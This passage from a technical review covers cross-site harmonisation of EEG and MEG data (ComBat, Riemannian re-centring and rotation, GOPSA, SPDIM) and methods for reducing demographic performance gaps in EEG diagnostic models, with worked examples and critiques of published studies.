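Bott, Zebhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring electroencephalographic chronic pain biomarkers*, used ComBat to pool resting EEG from 614 people with chronic pain. The eight datasets came from Australia, Germany, Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and were recorded with 19 to 128 electrodes. They ran all recordings through the same cleaning software and kept the first 192 clean two-second segments from each person. They then applied ComBat, set to preserve age-related differences, and converted each person's pain rating to a z-score within their site.

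ComBat can only correct sites for which it has estimated γ and δ, so it can't directly correct data from a new site. Bott and colleagues trained their model on seven studies and tested it on the eighth. They treated each test patient as if they had come from each of the seven training sites in turn, and averaged the seven predictions. This makes the model usable at a new site, but for a linear model like theirs, it leaves that site's own shift in the predictions.

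A model trained only on the largest Munich dataset did not generalize to the other seven (the correlation between predicted and reported pain was 0.06). Training on the pooled data gave a correlation of 0.14 when the model was tested on people left out one at a time, and 0.12 when it was tested on whole studies left out. Bott and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a link, but the model explains only about 2% of the variation in pain. The pooled data also gave evidence against links between pain and alpha peak frequency or theta, alpha or beta power, which earlier, smaller studies had proposed as markers. Converting pain to z-scores within each site was cautious, because it removed any real differences in average pain between sites.

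### Re-centring, re-scaling and rotation

Models that use covariance matrices need a correction that treats the matrix as a whole. Mellot, Collas and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonizing and aligning M/EEG datasets with covariance-based techniques*, explain why with a simple model of how signals reach the sensors. Each sensor records a mixture of the brain's sources, so a person's covariance matrix is

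C = A E Aᵀ,

where E is the covariance of the sources and A is the mixing matrix. A depends on the shape of the head, the positions of the sensors and the device. Two sites can have different matrices C even if their patients' brains produce identical activity.

Re-centring uses M, the Riemannian mean of all the site's matrices, and replaces each C with

C′ = M^(−1/2) C M^(−1/2).

Each site's average then becomes the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new amplifier that doubles every voltage multiplies C and M by four, so C′ stays the same. The model's input is usually log(C′), written as a list of numbers.

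Re-scaling makes the spread of people around their site's average the same at every site. Let d be the mean squared Riemannian distance between a site's matrices and their mean. Raising each re-centred matrix to the power 1/√d sets this spread to 1. The step suits cases where source strengths vary more among patients at one site than at the other.

Rotation deals with what re-centring leaves behind. Any mixing matrix is the product of a stretching part and a rotation Q. Re-centring removes the stretching part, but the result is still Q E Qᵀ, so two sites can have the same average while the same brain activity points in different directions. If Z_S and Z_T hold the source and target people's lists of numbers, the paired version finds the rotation R that minimises

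‖ R Z_T − Z_S ‖.

This method requires the same people in both datasets, in the same order. An unpaired version matches the main directions of variation in each dataset, but it failed in simulations when the mixing matrices differed strongly or varied from person to person, and it did no better than chance on real recordings.

| Step | Difference it corrects | What it needs from the new site |
|---|---|---|
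| Re-centring | Amplification, and most effects of head shape and sensor position | Unlabelled recordings |
| Re-scaling | Wider or narrower variation between people | Unlabelled recordings |
| Paired rotation | The rest of the difference in mixing | The same people recorded in both settings |

### What the steps gained on real recordings

Mellot and colleagues tested the alignment steps by predicting age. They used MEG recordings of 646 adults at rest, while watching and listening to stimuli, and while pressing a button in response to stimuli. They also trained a model on 1,385 normal EEGs from Temple University Hospital and tested it on LEMON, a research dataset of 213 people from Leipzig recorded with a different device.

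| Test | R² without alignment | Most useful step | Gain in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, rest to stimuli, same people | about 0.70 | Paired rotation | 0.13 |
| MEG, rest to button-pressing, same people | about 0.70 | Paired rotation | 0.17 |
| MEG, rest to stimuli, different people | 0.55 | Re-centring | 0.10 |
| MEG, rest to button-pressing, different people | 0.54 | Re-centring | 0.05 |
| EEG, Temple to Leipzig, different people | 0.26 | Re-centring | 0.18 |

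After re-centring, the Temple model reached an R² of 0.44 in Leipzig, compared with 0.54 for a model trained and tested within the Leipzig data. Re-scaling did not further improve this type of model. Re-centring did not help when the training and test recordings came from the two MEG tasks with stimuli, because the signals were already similar.

The rotation results are of limited use to hospitals, which rarely have patients who were also recorded at the training site. The EEG result is more relevant, although the two datasets shared only 15 channels and all participants were healthy. Better cleaning can also provide some of the benefit of alignment. The network that Hajhassani and colleagues trained on Temple data reached its R² of 0.63 on the Leipzig recordings with artefact removal but no alignment. The two studies used different models, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.63 cannot be attributed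 to cleaning alone.

### How removing the site average can remove age

The covariance matrix for a single channel is one number, the channel's power, so re-centring subtracts the site's average log power from each person's log power. Suppose log power would be 3.0 at age 0 and falls by 0.01 a year. Site A recorded people aged 20, 30 and 40. Site B recorded people aged 60, 70 and 80, with an amplifier that adds 0.5 to log power.

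| Site | Real age | Log power | Predicted age, no alignment | Predicted age, re-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2.8 | 20 | 20 |
| A | 30 | 2.7 | 30 | 30 |
| A | 40 | 2.6 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 2.9 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 2.8 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 2.7 | 30 | 40 |

A model trained at site A learns that age = 300 − 100 × log power. Participants at site B are 40 years older on average, which lowers their average log power by 0.4, but their amplifier raises it by 0.5, so the model's predictions there are 50 years too low. Re-centring subtracts each site's average log power, 2.7 at site A and 2.8 at site B. This removes the effect of age along with that of the amplifier, so both groups now have the same average and the predictions for site B are still 40 years too low. If both sites had used the same amplifier, the model would have been exactly right without re-centring, and re-centring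 would have introduced the 40-year error.

Re-centring therefore helps only when the equipment shifts the predictions by more than the difference in average age. This may be why it worked between Temple and Leipzig.

ComBat can avoid the error if researchers name age as a characteristic to preserve. Within each site, log power falls by 0.01 a year, so the 40-year age difference accounts for −0.4. The site averages differ by +0.1, so the site effect must be 0.5. ComBat would assign −0.25 to A and +0.25 to B, and removing these lets one rule fit all six people. The calculation requires people of several ages at each site and the same rate of decline with age at both.

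Preserving age also requires knowing everyone's age, so it is not possible when the model is predicting age. Preserving diagnosis has the same problem when the model is predicting diagnosis, because it would add information about the test patients' diagnoses to their signals, which is a form of data leakage. Bott and colleagues preserved age in every analysis except the one that predicted it.

### GOPSA

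Mellot and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2024, which they call Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation, or GOPSA. It moves each site only part of the way to the common centre. For site k, with Riemannian mean M_k, the model's input is

φ(C, α_k) = log( M_k^(−α_k/2) C M_k^(−α_k/2) ),

with α_k between 0 and 1. At 0 the site stays where it is, and at 1 this is ordinary re-centring. During training, a computer searches for the α_k of every site and for one set of regression weights β, shared by all sites, that together minimise

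Σ over sites k, Σ over people i of ( y_ki − βᵀ φ(C_ki, α_k) )²,

where y is the person's age or other outcome. The regression also has a penalty on large weights.

At a new site, researchers keep the weights β fixed and choose only one number, α_T, so that the average prediction equals the site's true average outcome. They must know that average in advance, but they do not need any individual's outcome or access to the training data.

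In the two-site example, suppose researchers keep the model from site A unchanged and know that people at site B average 70 years of age. Moving site B by α_T = 0.18 subtracts 0.18 × 2.8, or 0.5, from its log power. The predictions become 60, 70 and 80, the same as if 50 years were added to every uncorrected prediction. With one channel, GOPSA is equivalent to adding a separate constant to each site's predictions, but with many channels the two can differ because moving a matrix also changes how its channels combine.

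Mellot and colleagues tested this on the multinational HarMNqEEG data. They trained on five different combinations of the 14 sites and predicted the ages of people at the remaining sites. At each remaining site, they used half of the people to estimate the average age and the other half for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. The table gives the average R².

| Training sites | Same guess for everyone at a site (its average age) | No alignment | Full re-centring | A constant for each site | GOPSA |
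|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, Chongqing, Germany, Switzerland | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.32 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Bern, Cuba (CHBMP), Switzerland | 0.25 | −0.07 | −1.36 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Barbados, Colombia, Germany | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Cuba 2003, Malaysia, Russia, Switzerland | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Barbados, Bern, Chongqing, Colombia, Cuba 1990, Germany, Russia | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
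| Average | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Full re-centring gave larger errors than no alignment in every row, as expected from the two-site example when sites have very different ages. Its average error was 17.0 years, compared with 12.0 without alignment and 8.4 with GOPSA.

GOPSA's average error was only 0.27 years, or about three months, lower than that of a separate constant for each site. The difference was statistically significant in all five combinations, but GOPSA had a significantly higher R² in only three. With the seven training sites, the separate constants had a higher R². Mellot and colleagues report no significant difference in R² for Barbados, Colombia and Germany, or in how well the methods ranked people by age for Cuba 2003, Malaysia, Russia and Switzerland. With Bern, Cuba and Switzerland as training sites, a neural network without any alignment ranked people slightly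 better than GOPSA (rank correlation 0.75 against 0.72).

Much of the gain also comes from being given each site's average age. Guessing that average for everyone at a site gives an error of 9.6 years, and the EEG and the alignment together reduced this by only 1.3 years. The known average largely determines where each site is placed, since the values of α followed the sites' average ages almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), which Mellot and colleagues describe as a direct consequence of the optimisation.

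Because GOPSA relies on a known average for each country, it would erase any real difference in brain-age gaps between countries, as would shifting predictions to match each country's average age. In a diagnostic model, the known average would be the share of patients who are ill, and an error of 10 percentage points in that share shifts the average prediction by the same amount.

### Later methods

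Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, worked out what re-centring does when classes such as diagnoses or sleep stages are unequally common at different sites. In their model, a person's re-centred signal is

Q [ B (1_y − π_j) + noise ] Qᵀ,

where 1_y marks the person's class, π_j lists the share of each class at site j, and B translates classes into signals. If the shares are the same everywhere, π_j is a constant and re-centring works. If they differ, they leak into every signal.

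If a measure averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a false alarm rate of 16% at any clinic. Re-centring subtracts each clinic's mean from its data. At a clinic where 40% of patients are ill, healthy people then average −0.4 and ill people 0.6, so the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy is 0.1 and the false alarm rate is still 16%. At a screening programme where 5% are ill, healthy people average −0.05, and the same cut-off flags 38% of them.

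The formula implies a more serious problem when researchers re-centre each person separately, as they often do for brain-computer interfaces. This method is reasonable when a person's state changes during the recording. But when the label is a diagnosis, all of one person's segments share it, so 1_y − π_j is zero and the average signal retains no trace of the disease.

SPDIM adds one learned correction per site after re-centring. It learns this correction from the model's own predictions on the new recordings instead of a known average, choosing the one that makes each prediction confident while keeping the predictions varied overall. SPDIM outperformed earlier methods on sleep staging and brain-computer interfaces. Sleep staging suits this approach because a normal night contains all the stages, but rewarding varied predictions could be risky in a screening programme where nearly everyone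 is healthy.

*Rectifying Geometric Misalignment* (2026) extends SPDIM to recordings that arrive continuously, where standard alignment fails badly if the mix of classes changes. *SPDAlign* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing rotation step. The method estimates which target recordings correspond to which source recordings, finds the rotation that best fits those matches, and repeats the two steps. It therefore doesn't need labels from the new site or the same people at both sites. It was tested on imagined movements, mental workload, stress and driving fatigue, all of which vary within a person, so its value for diagnosis is still unknown.

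### How many patients a new site needs

Alignment without labels needs recordings from enough people to estimate the site's average. With n people, the error in the average of one measure is about 1/√n of the standard deviation between people. For 20 people that is 0.22 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of opening the eyes on the alpha peak frequency. This error shifts everyone at the site in the same direction, and recording the same 20 people for longer hardly reduces it. The Leipzig test had 213 people for estimating the average, and the studies in the chronic-pain analysis had 47 to 123 each.

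GOPSA also needs the average outcome. A hospital can easily calculate average age from its patients' dates of birth, but the share of patients who are ill is harder to estimate. If 50 patients have been diagnosed as either ill or healthy and 10 of them are ill, the 95% margin of error on the share is about 11 percentage points.

Another option is to record some people on both the old and the new equipment. The review *Image harmonization* calls this prospective harmonisation, because researchers must plan it before collecting data. It separates the effect of the equipment from differences between patients, but it takes more people than one might expect. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) uses recordings of 16 people wearing two EEG systems at once. The researchers described each recording with 225 numbers, estimated the difference between the systems from some of the people, and measured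 how much of it remained in the others. With eight people and 16 paired recordings each, half of the difference remained. More recordings per person soon stop helping, because the difference between the systems varies from person to person.

### When alignment is justified

Alignment is justified when sites measure the brain differently, a given brain activity means the same thing at each site, and the outcome is either equally common at each site or has a known average there. Researchers can test part of this by checking that a well-established effect survives the correction. Nugent and colleagues used the rise in alpha power when people close their eyes. In 332 people recorded with eyes open and closed, all the harmonisation methods they tried preserved this rise. When they compared different people, the RELIEF method distorted it. Researchers should also compare any aligned model with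 the same model without alignment, which would have exposed the failure of full re-centring on the HarMNqEEG data.

None of these methods can fix concept shift, because unlabelled recordings do not show what a signal means. If two hospitals have the same distribution of signals, but strong beta activity usually indicates illness at one and sedative use at the other, alignment makes the same correction at both. Knowing the share of ill patients does not help if that share is the same at both hospitals.

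Correcting by site also leaves differences between groups within a site largely unchanged, because men and women at one hospital get the same adjustment. Kurbatskaya and colleagues applied ComBat to their Parkinson's recordings, but their model still detected the disease in a much smaller share of female patients than male patients.

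## Training and adapting a model for groups it serves badly

To close a gap in a model's performance between men and women at the same hospital, researchers have to change the training data, the training objective, the model's inputs or the rule that turns a score into a decision. The table orders these options by how much a doctor must know about each new patient.

| Option | Needed for training | Needed for each new patient |
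|---|---|---|
| More patients from the group | New recordings with diagnoses | EEG |
| Reweighting, worst-group training, adversarial training | Group of every training patient | EEG |
| Age or sex as an input | Age or sex of every training patient | EEG, age or sex |
| Fine-tuning or a separate cut-off per group | Enough diagnosed patients in every group | EEG, group |
| Comparison with the patient's own baseline | Data on how stable the EEG is over years | EEG, an earlier recording |

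### More patients, or more weight for the ones available

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training patients,

Σ over groups g of π_g × R_g(f),

where π_g is the group's share of the patients and R_g(f) is the model's error in that group. Recruiting more patients from a badly served group increases π_g and gives the model more examples of the disease in that group.

Recruiting more patients from a group will not correct errors that a shortage of patients did not cause. The Parkinson's model of Kurbatskaya and colleagues missed more ill women than ill men, although it was trained on slightly more women than men. The apnoea models did better for girls although boys outnumbered them, and Manjunath and colleagues found this gap even in a model that used raw voltages. Before recruiting more patients, researchers can train the model on a quarter, a half and all of the group's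 existing patients. If the group's error stops falling as patients are added, more patients of the same kind will probably not help.

Reweighting needs no new patients. Each training example of a person with diagnosis y and sex s gets the weight

β = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | S = s).

*Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* applies this formula to the Mumtaz data set, where 13 of 21 women and 17 of 37 men have depression. Healthy women get a weight of 1.27, depressed women 0.84, depressed men 1.13 and healthy men 0.89. Depressed people then make up 52% of the weight in each sex, so sex alone no longer predicts the diagnosis.

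These weights do not correct the shortage of women, who still have 21/58 of the total weight. Researchers can give women more weight, or resample so that every training batch has equal numbers from each group. But eight healthy women with a weight of 1.27 count as about ten without adding information about any other woman. Weights also have little effect on a large network that fits every training example almost perfectly, because multiplying an error near zero by 1.27 leaves it near zero.

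### Worst-group training and the price of a smaller gap

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average with the highest error in any group:

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f).

Worst-group training repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest error. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that the method needs each person's group label during training but not necessarily afterwards. Researchers may not know which group to protect. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an automatic search found a badly served subgroup in which many patients had pacemakers, and the researchers used that subgroup for worst-group training.

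In the slow-alpha example from the first section, suppose 80% of a clinic's patients are aged 20, the other 20% are aged 80, and half of each age group is ill. A model that uses only the alpha peak must apply the same cut-off to everyone.

| Training | Cut-off | Error at age 20 | Error at age 80 | Errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 9.1 Hz | 22.9% | 28.3% | 240 |
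| Lowest worst-group error | 8.8 Hz | 24.9% | 24.9% | 249 |
| Lowest average error, with age as an input | 9.25 Hz at 20, 8.35 Hz at 80 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 227 |

Worst-group training closes the gap by making about 16 more errors among the 800 younger patients and seven fewer among the 200 older ones. That trade-off can be reasonable if errors harm older patients more, or if older patients have fewer other ways to get a diagnosis. A smaller gap is hard to defend when no group gains, as with the ECG foundation model tested by Patel and colleagues. The approach in the last row of the table avoids the trade-off, so researchers should look for missing information before they accept worse results for anyone.

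Worst-group training can also concentrate on the wrong group. For example, part of a sleep stager's error for patients with apnoea comes from labels on which experts disagree. The method would keep adding weight to these patients, taking weight from the other groups, but could not remove that error.

### Hiding the group from the model

Adversarial training tries to remove demographic information from the model's internal representation of the EEG. It uses three networks. An encoder h turns the EEG into a shorter list of numbers, a classifier f diagnoses from that list, and an adversary a tries to guess the person's group A from the same list. Researchers train h and f to minimise

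E[ℓ(f(h(X)), Y)] − λ E[ℓ(a(h(X)), A)],

while the adversary learns to guess as well as it can. The number λ sets how strongly the objective rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail.

If the groups differ in how common the disease is, removing all trace of group membership from the model's representation limits how accurate diagnosis can be. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of patients over 75 and under 60, and 40% of the older group and 10% of the younger group have dementia. If the representation carries no trace of age, the classifier flags the same share of both groups, and whatever that share is, it is wrong for at least 15% of patients. Researchers can avoid this by having the adversary compare only people with the same diagnosis, which amounts to equalised odds.

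Adversarial training, in which an encoder learns to hide age or sex from a second classifier (the adversary), can discard real physiology. Both ageing and dementia slow the alpha rhythm. An encoder that has only the alpha peak, and not the patient's age, cannot correct for age. It can hide age only by making the peak frequency less precise, which also obscures signs of dementia. Hiding sex might do less harm if the sex differences come from skull thickness or muscle, but studies of sex classifiers have not established whether they do. Researchers therefore have to compare sensitivity and specificity in each group with and without the adversary. They should also train a new classifier to predict the group from the encoder's output, because a weak adversary may miss group information that is still there.

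### Age, sex or race as an input

The opposite approach is to give the model the person's group, A, as an input. The model then learns P(Y | X, A) instead of P(Y | X), so in the slow-alpha example each age has its own cut-off.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Demographic Factors on Subject-Independent EEG-Based Emotion Recognition Approaches*, Douglas, Oosterhuis and Valderrama (2026) added age, sex and nationality to a network that used EEG to classify the emotions of people watching films as negative, neutral or positive. One branch of the network turned the EEG into 16 numbers and another did the same for the demographic data. The network then combined the two using learned weights that add up to 1. The researchers tested each of 31 people with a model trained on the other 30. Accuracy was 80.2%, 80.5% and 88.8% for the three emotions, an average of 83.2%, compared with about 82% from EEG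 alone.

A gain of about one percentage point in 31 people is weak evidence. The Chinese, French and German participants also watched different films in different studies, so the network may have used nationality to recognise the study.

A diagnostic model can use a patient's age in two ways. It can compare the patient with what is normal at that age, which is useful everywhere, and it can rely on how common the disease was at that age in the training data, which may differ at another hospital. Researchers can keep the first use and reduce the second by giving the model age-adjusted z-scores instead of age, or by reweighting the training data so that the disease is equally common at every age.

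The case for using race as an input is much weaker than the case for using age. Race has no known direct effect on the resting EEG comparable to that of age, and in a data set it can be a proxy for hair, equipment or access to doctors. Suppose a disease affects 20% of people in each of two ethnic groups, but doctors diagnose only half of the cases in one group. A model with ethnicity as an input would learn to give patients in that group about half the risk for the same EEG. Leaving ethnicity out does not correct the labels, but it removes the most direct way for the model to learn that mistake. Researchers still need to record race to compare results between groups, which is how Patel and colleagues used it. The case for using sex is stronger than for race but weaker than for age, and including it makes sense where it improves results for both sexes on data from other hospitals.

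### Fine-tuning sleep stagers for each group

Fine-tuning starts from a model trained on everyone, with settings θ₀, and continues training on one group only. A low learning rate keeps the settings close to θ₀, roughly as if the researchers minimised

average error in group g + μ ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where μ sets the cost of moving away from θ₀.

Hossain and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography*, trained a network on overnight recordings from a cohort of 100 patients at a Duke University sleep clinic in the United States. They then fine-tuned copies for groups defined by sex, age, apnoea severity and pairs of these. They measured agreement with the technicians' labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The network scored 0.589 before fine-tuning.

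The researchers report that 35 of 37 fine-tuned models beat the original model, but their results tables list 35 fine-tuned models, of which 31 did. The next table shows the average kappa over all 100 patients for each way of dividing them. The margins of error are rough because the study does not report how much kappa varied from person to person. They are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.15, which fits the variation between test folds for two of the three networks the researchers compared. The network they chose varied less.

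| Patients divided by | People per group | Average kappa | Gain over 0.589 | Margin of error for one group | Groups below 0.589 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 45 and 55 | 0.652 | 0.063 | 0.04 | 0 of 2 |
| Apnoea severity | 24 to 26 | 0.648 | 0.059 | 0.06 | 0 of 4 |
| Age | 33 or 34 | 0.640 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0 of 3 |
| Sex and severity | 8 to 16 | 0.635 | 0.046 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 1 of 8 |
| Age and severity | 5 to 14 | 0.623 | 0.034 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 2 of 12 |

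In the two bottom rows, only three of the 20 groups differed from 0.589 by more than their margin. The largest gain, 0.181, was in eight people under 50 without apnoea, who are probably the easiest for any model to stage.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the baseline of 0.589 is the original network's kappa for all 100 patients, not for the group in question, so a high score may only mean that a group is easy. The averages in the table avoid this problem because each row covers all patients, and they suggest that fine-tuning helped. But dividing patients by sex, severity or age gave similar gains, so the benefit may come from a second round of training at a lower learning rate rather than from matching the model to the group. Fine-tuning on random groups of the same size would have tested this.

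Some test data may also have leaked into training. Hossain and Kshirsagar's rule was to test each fold of people with a version of the original network that had not trained on any of them. But for the paired groups they had five versions and only three test folds, so the rule could hold for a whole group only if all its members happened to fall into three of the five original folds. That is unlikely for the larger groups.

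A model can also fail on one sleep stage despite a higher kappa. The model for people over 65 with moderate apnoea had a kappa of 0.612, better than the baseline, but its F1 score for deep sleep was 0.028. Deep sleep made up only 3% of the data, so a handful of older patients provides very few examples of it.

### Separate cut-offs

A separate cut-off changes only the final decision. If failing to flag an ill person costs C_miss and flagging a healthy person costs C_alarm, the cheapest rule is to flag everyone whose probability of illness is above

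C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off should be a predicted risk of 20%. The same cut-off applies to every group if that ratio is the same and the model is calibrated in each. If the ratio is the same but one group needs a different cut-off, the model's scores are miscalibrated for that group. Recalibrating them solves the same problem as changing the cut-off and keeps the probabilities meaningful. Separate cut-offs are useful when the aim is equal sensitivity across groups.

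The reliability of a separate cut-off depends on the sample used to set it. If researchers set one to catch 80% of ill women using the 11 in the test of the Parkinson's model, its sensitivity in other women could easily be anywhere from 56% to 100%. With 100 ill women, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%. Separate cut-offs also cannot help if the model is poor at ranking a group's ill patients above its healthy ones.

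### Five corrections for depression models

*Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* tests several of these ideas on three data sets. The last column gives the share of people with depression in the sex with fewer participants, divided by the share in the other sex.

| Data set | Women: depressed, healthy | Men: depressed, healthy | Total | Ratio of depressed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
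| Mumtaz | 13, 8 | 17, 20 | 58 | 1.35 |
| MODMA | 11, 9 | 13, 20 | 53 | 1.40 |
| Rest | 34, 40 | 12, 35 | 121 | 0.56 |

The researchers trained three networks. Deep-Asymmetry takes a matrix of differences in power between pairs of electrodes, GTSAN takes the power in each frequency band for every second, and 1DCNN-LSTM combines filters along the signal with a memory for earlier moments. They report no GTSAN results for Rest, which leaves eight combinations of network and data set. They applied five corrections to each:

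- Mixup creates extra examples for the smaller sex by blending two existing ones, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends the labels in the same proportion.
- Massaging changes some diagnoses until depression is equally common in both sexes. In Mumtaz this is equivalent to relabelling about two depressed women as healthy and two healthy men as depressed.
- Reweighting uses the weights β.
- A fairness penalty adds λ₁ |difference in sensitivity| + λ₂ |difference in false alarm rate| to the training objective, with both differences estimated from each small batch of examples.
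- Reject-option classification changes uncertain decisions. It reclassifies members of the smaller sex with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, which in effect lowers their cut-off for depression.

The study uses ratios between the smaller and the larger sex group and counts values from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair. The ratio of sensitivities was in that range for all eight combinations before any correction. The equalised-odds ratio, which appears to compare false alarm rates, was usually outside it.

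| Correction | Average change in accuracy | Equalised-odds ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (average accuracy 93.1%) | 1 of 8 |
| Mixup | 0.0 points | 1 of 8 |
| Massaging | −6.0 points | 1 of 8 |
| Reweighting | −3.3 points | 1 of 8 |
| Fairness penalty | −4.2 points | 3 of 8 |
| Reject option | −0.5 points | 1 of 8 |

The study concludes that no correction works consistently. Three corrections brought the equalised-odds ratio closer to 1 in MODMA, but mostly with lower accuracy. In seven of eight cases, the reject option flagged more people of whichever sex had fewer participants. This brought the overall shares of men and women flagged closer together in Rest, where the networks flagged men less often than women, and pushed them further apart in the other two data sets, where the networks already flagged women more often.

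Some of the measured bias comes from how the study measures it. One of its measures compares the share of each sex that a network flags as having depression, and counts unequal shares as bias. A perfect network, which would flag exactly the people with depression, would fail this criterion on all three data sets, with ratios of 1.35, 1.40 and 0.56, because the rate of depression differs between the sexes in each one.

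The equalised-odds ratio does not work well because the Mumtaz dataset includes only eight healthy women. One false alarm is a rate of 12.5% among them and 5% among the 20 healthy men. The ratio is infinite if the only false alarm is in a woman and zero if it is in a man. When errors are counted per person, a network must make at least four false alarms, one in a woman and three in men, for the ratio to fall between 0.8 and 1.2. A network that classifies more than 54 of the 58 people correctly therefore cannot meet that criterion.

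This happened to 1DCNN-LSTM, whose ratio went from infinity to zero after mixup while its accuracy went from 99.5% to 99.4%. Corrections that make a network worse can also look successful, because more false alarms make the ratio less extreme. Reweighting brought GTSAN's ratio in MODMA from infinity to 1.21 while its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 84.6%. The difference between the two false alarm rates would be more stable, but eight women are too few to estimate it reliably. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate for women could be as high as 37%.

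### Did the way the data were split produce accuracies near 99%?

The study says it used splits provided by the data sets' owners, but does not say whether those splits kept each person's segments together. Testing each of the 58 people once could not produce an accuracy of 99.5%, so the researchers must have scored segments or averaged several runs. Leakage is a reasonable suspicion, and *TRI-DEP* (2025), a study of depression that also uses MODMA, reports that many earlier studies do not describe their splits clearly.

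On the Mumtaz dataset, however, high accuracy is possible without leakage. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* (Ugail, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports an average balanced accuracy of 93.5% (95% confidence interval 89.6% to 96.8%) over ten splits by person of 56 participants, using a simple model and eight electrodes. *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (2026) reports classifying 95.3% of segments and 97.5% of people correctly, also with data split by person. Deep-Asymmetry's 98.5% is only slightly higher, and Kang, Kwon and colleagues (2020) had already reported 98.85% when they introduced the network in *Deep-Asymmetry*.

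It is harder to explain why GTSAN was 77.8% accurate on Mumtaz, where simple models do well, but 98.4% accurate on MODMA. Differences in how the two data sets were split, or in tuning, could be the cause. If segments from one person appeared in both the training and test sets, the fairness results would reflect how well the networks recognise particular men and women, and would be weak evidence of how well they diagnose new ones.

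### A patient's own earlier recording

A doctor who has a recording from when the patient was healthy can use it in place of a group average. Suppose the earlier alpha peak was x₀ at age a₀ and the new one is x₁ at age a₁. The expected new value is

μ(a₁) + r (x₀ − μ(a₀)),

where μ is the average for each age and r is the correlation between a person's recordings. Dividing the difference between x₁ and this value by σ√(1 − r²) gives a personal z-score.

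If a disease lowers the peak by 1.5 Hz, the standard deviation is 1 Hz and r is 0.73 (the five-year stability from Park and colleagues), a cut-off based only on the age average finds 50% of ill people at a 7% false alarm rate. The personal z-score finds 76% at the same rate. It also removes much of the effect of sex, country and head shape, since these stay the same for one person.

The method fails if the patient was already ill at the first recording. If the disease had lowered that peak by 0.75 Hz by then, the personal score would find only 46% of such patients, fewer than a score based on the age average does. A new amplifier, a new drug or a drowsier patient can also look like a change in the brain. People who have had little medical care are the least likely to have an earlier recording, so the method may make access less equal even as it reduces differences in accuracy.

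Calibrating a model to one person is easier when the state of interest changes during the recording. Douglas and colleagues standardised each participant's features within every session, which needs no labels and works because each session contains all three emotions. A diagnosis stays the same throughout a recording, so this method would remove the signs of disease along with the person's other characteristics, as re-centring each person separately does.

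### Foundation models

Foundation models seem well suited to small groups, because developers pre-train them on large amounts of unlabelled EEG, typically by hiding parts of each recording and training the network to fill them in. Researchers can then adapt the model to a diagnosis by training only a final layer or by fine-tuning the whole network.

In the 2026 benchmarks, full fine-tuning works better than keeping the model frozen. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten foundation models with two ordinary networks on 54 data sets, mostly by testing on people who were not in the training data. Seven of the ten ranked above EEGConformer, the stronger ordinary network, after fine-tuning, but only five did when frozen. Parkinson's disease was among the hardest tasks for all the models.

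Kontras and colleagues tested only frozen models, which partly explains their more negative conclusion. EEG foundation models did no better overall than general time-series models that had never trained on EEG. On seizure detection, a network with random weights scored 0.44, most of the foundation models scored within 0.05 of it, and the best two averaged 0.55. Brain-age gaps separated cognitively impaired people from healthy people of the same age with an AUROC of 0.59 at best. Accuracy on imagined movements fell below the threshold for beating chance once the researchers filtered out signals such as eye movements, which suggests that the models had been relying on those signals.

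The largest comparison, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to foundation models. Across more than 20,000 evaluations of 30 foundation models and 25 other models, the foundation models performed better on most tasks. Increasing one network's pre-training data from 600 to 30,000 hours of EEG raised its performance after fine-tuning by 6.7 points on people in the training data and by 4.2 points on new people.

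The benchmarks disagree about how much pre-training helps on small data sets, which matters most for small patient groups. Chen and colleagues compared pre-trained networks with identical networks trained from scratch. The average gain from pre-training was only 0.4 points with 2% of the labelled data, and grew to 8.2 points with all of it. Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026) conclude in *EEG-FM-Audit* that pre-training is indispensable when data are scarce, although they also found that well-tuned small networks sometimes matched foundation models. The disagreement may come from different definitions of scarcity, since a complete small data set can contain more people than 2% of a large one. Bomatter and Gouk's results fit that explanation, because pre-training helped with few participants but not when labels were scarcest.

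Lu and colleagues found that larger foundation models ranked higher, but Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and performance. Lu and colleagues also found that the number of data sets used for pre-training predicted a model's rank better than the number of people or hours did. This suggests that the variety of pre-training data matters more than the amount, but it is only a correlation across ten models that differ in many other ways. None of these experiments varied which patients the pre-training data came from, so they cannot show whether including more people from a badly served group would help that group.

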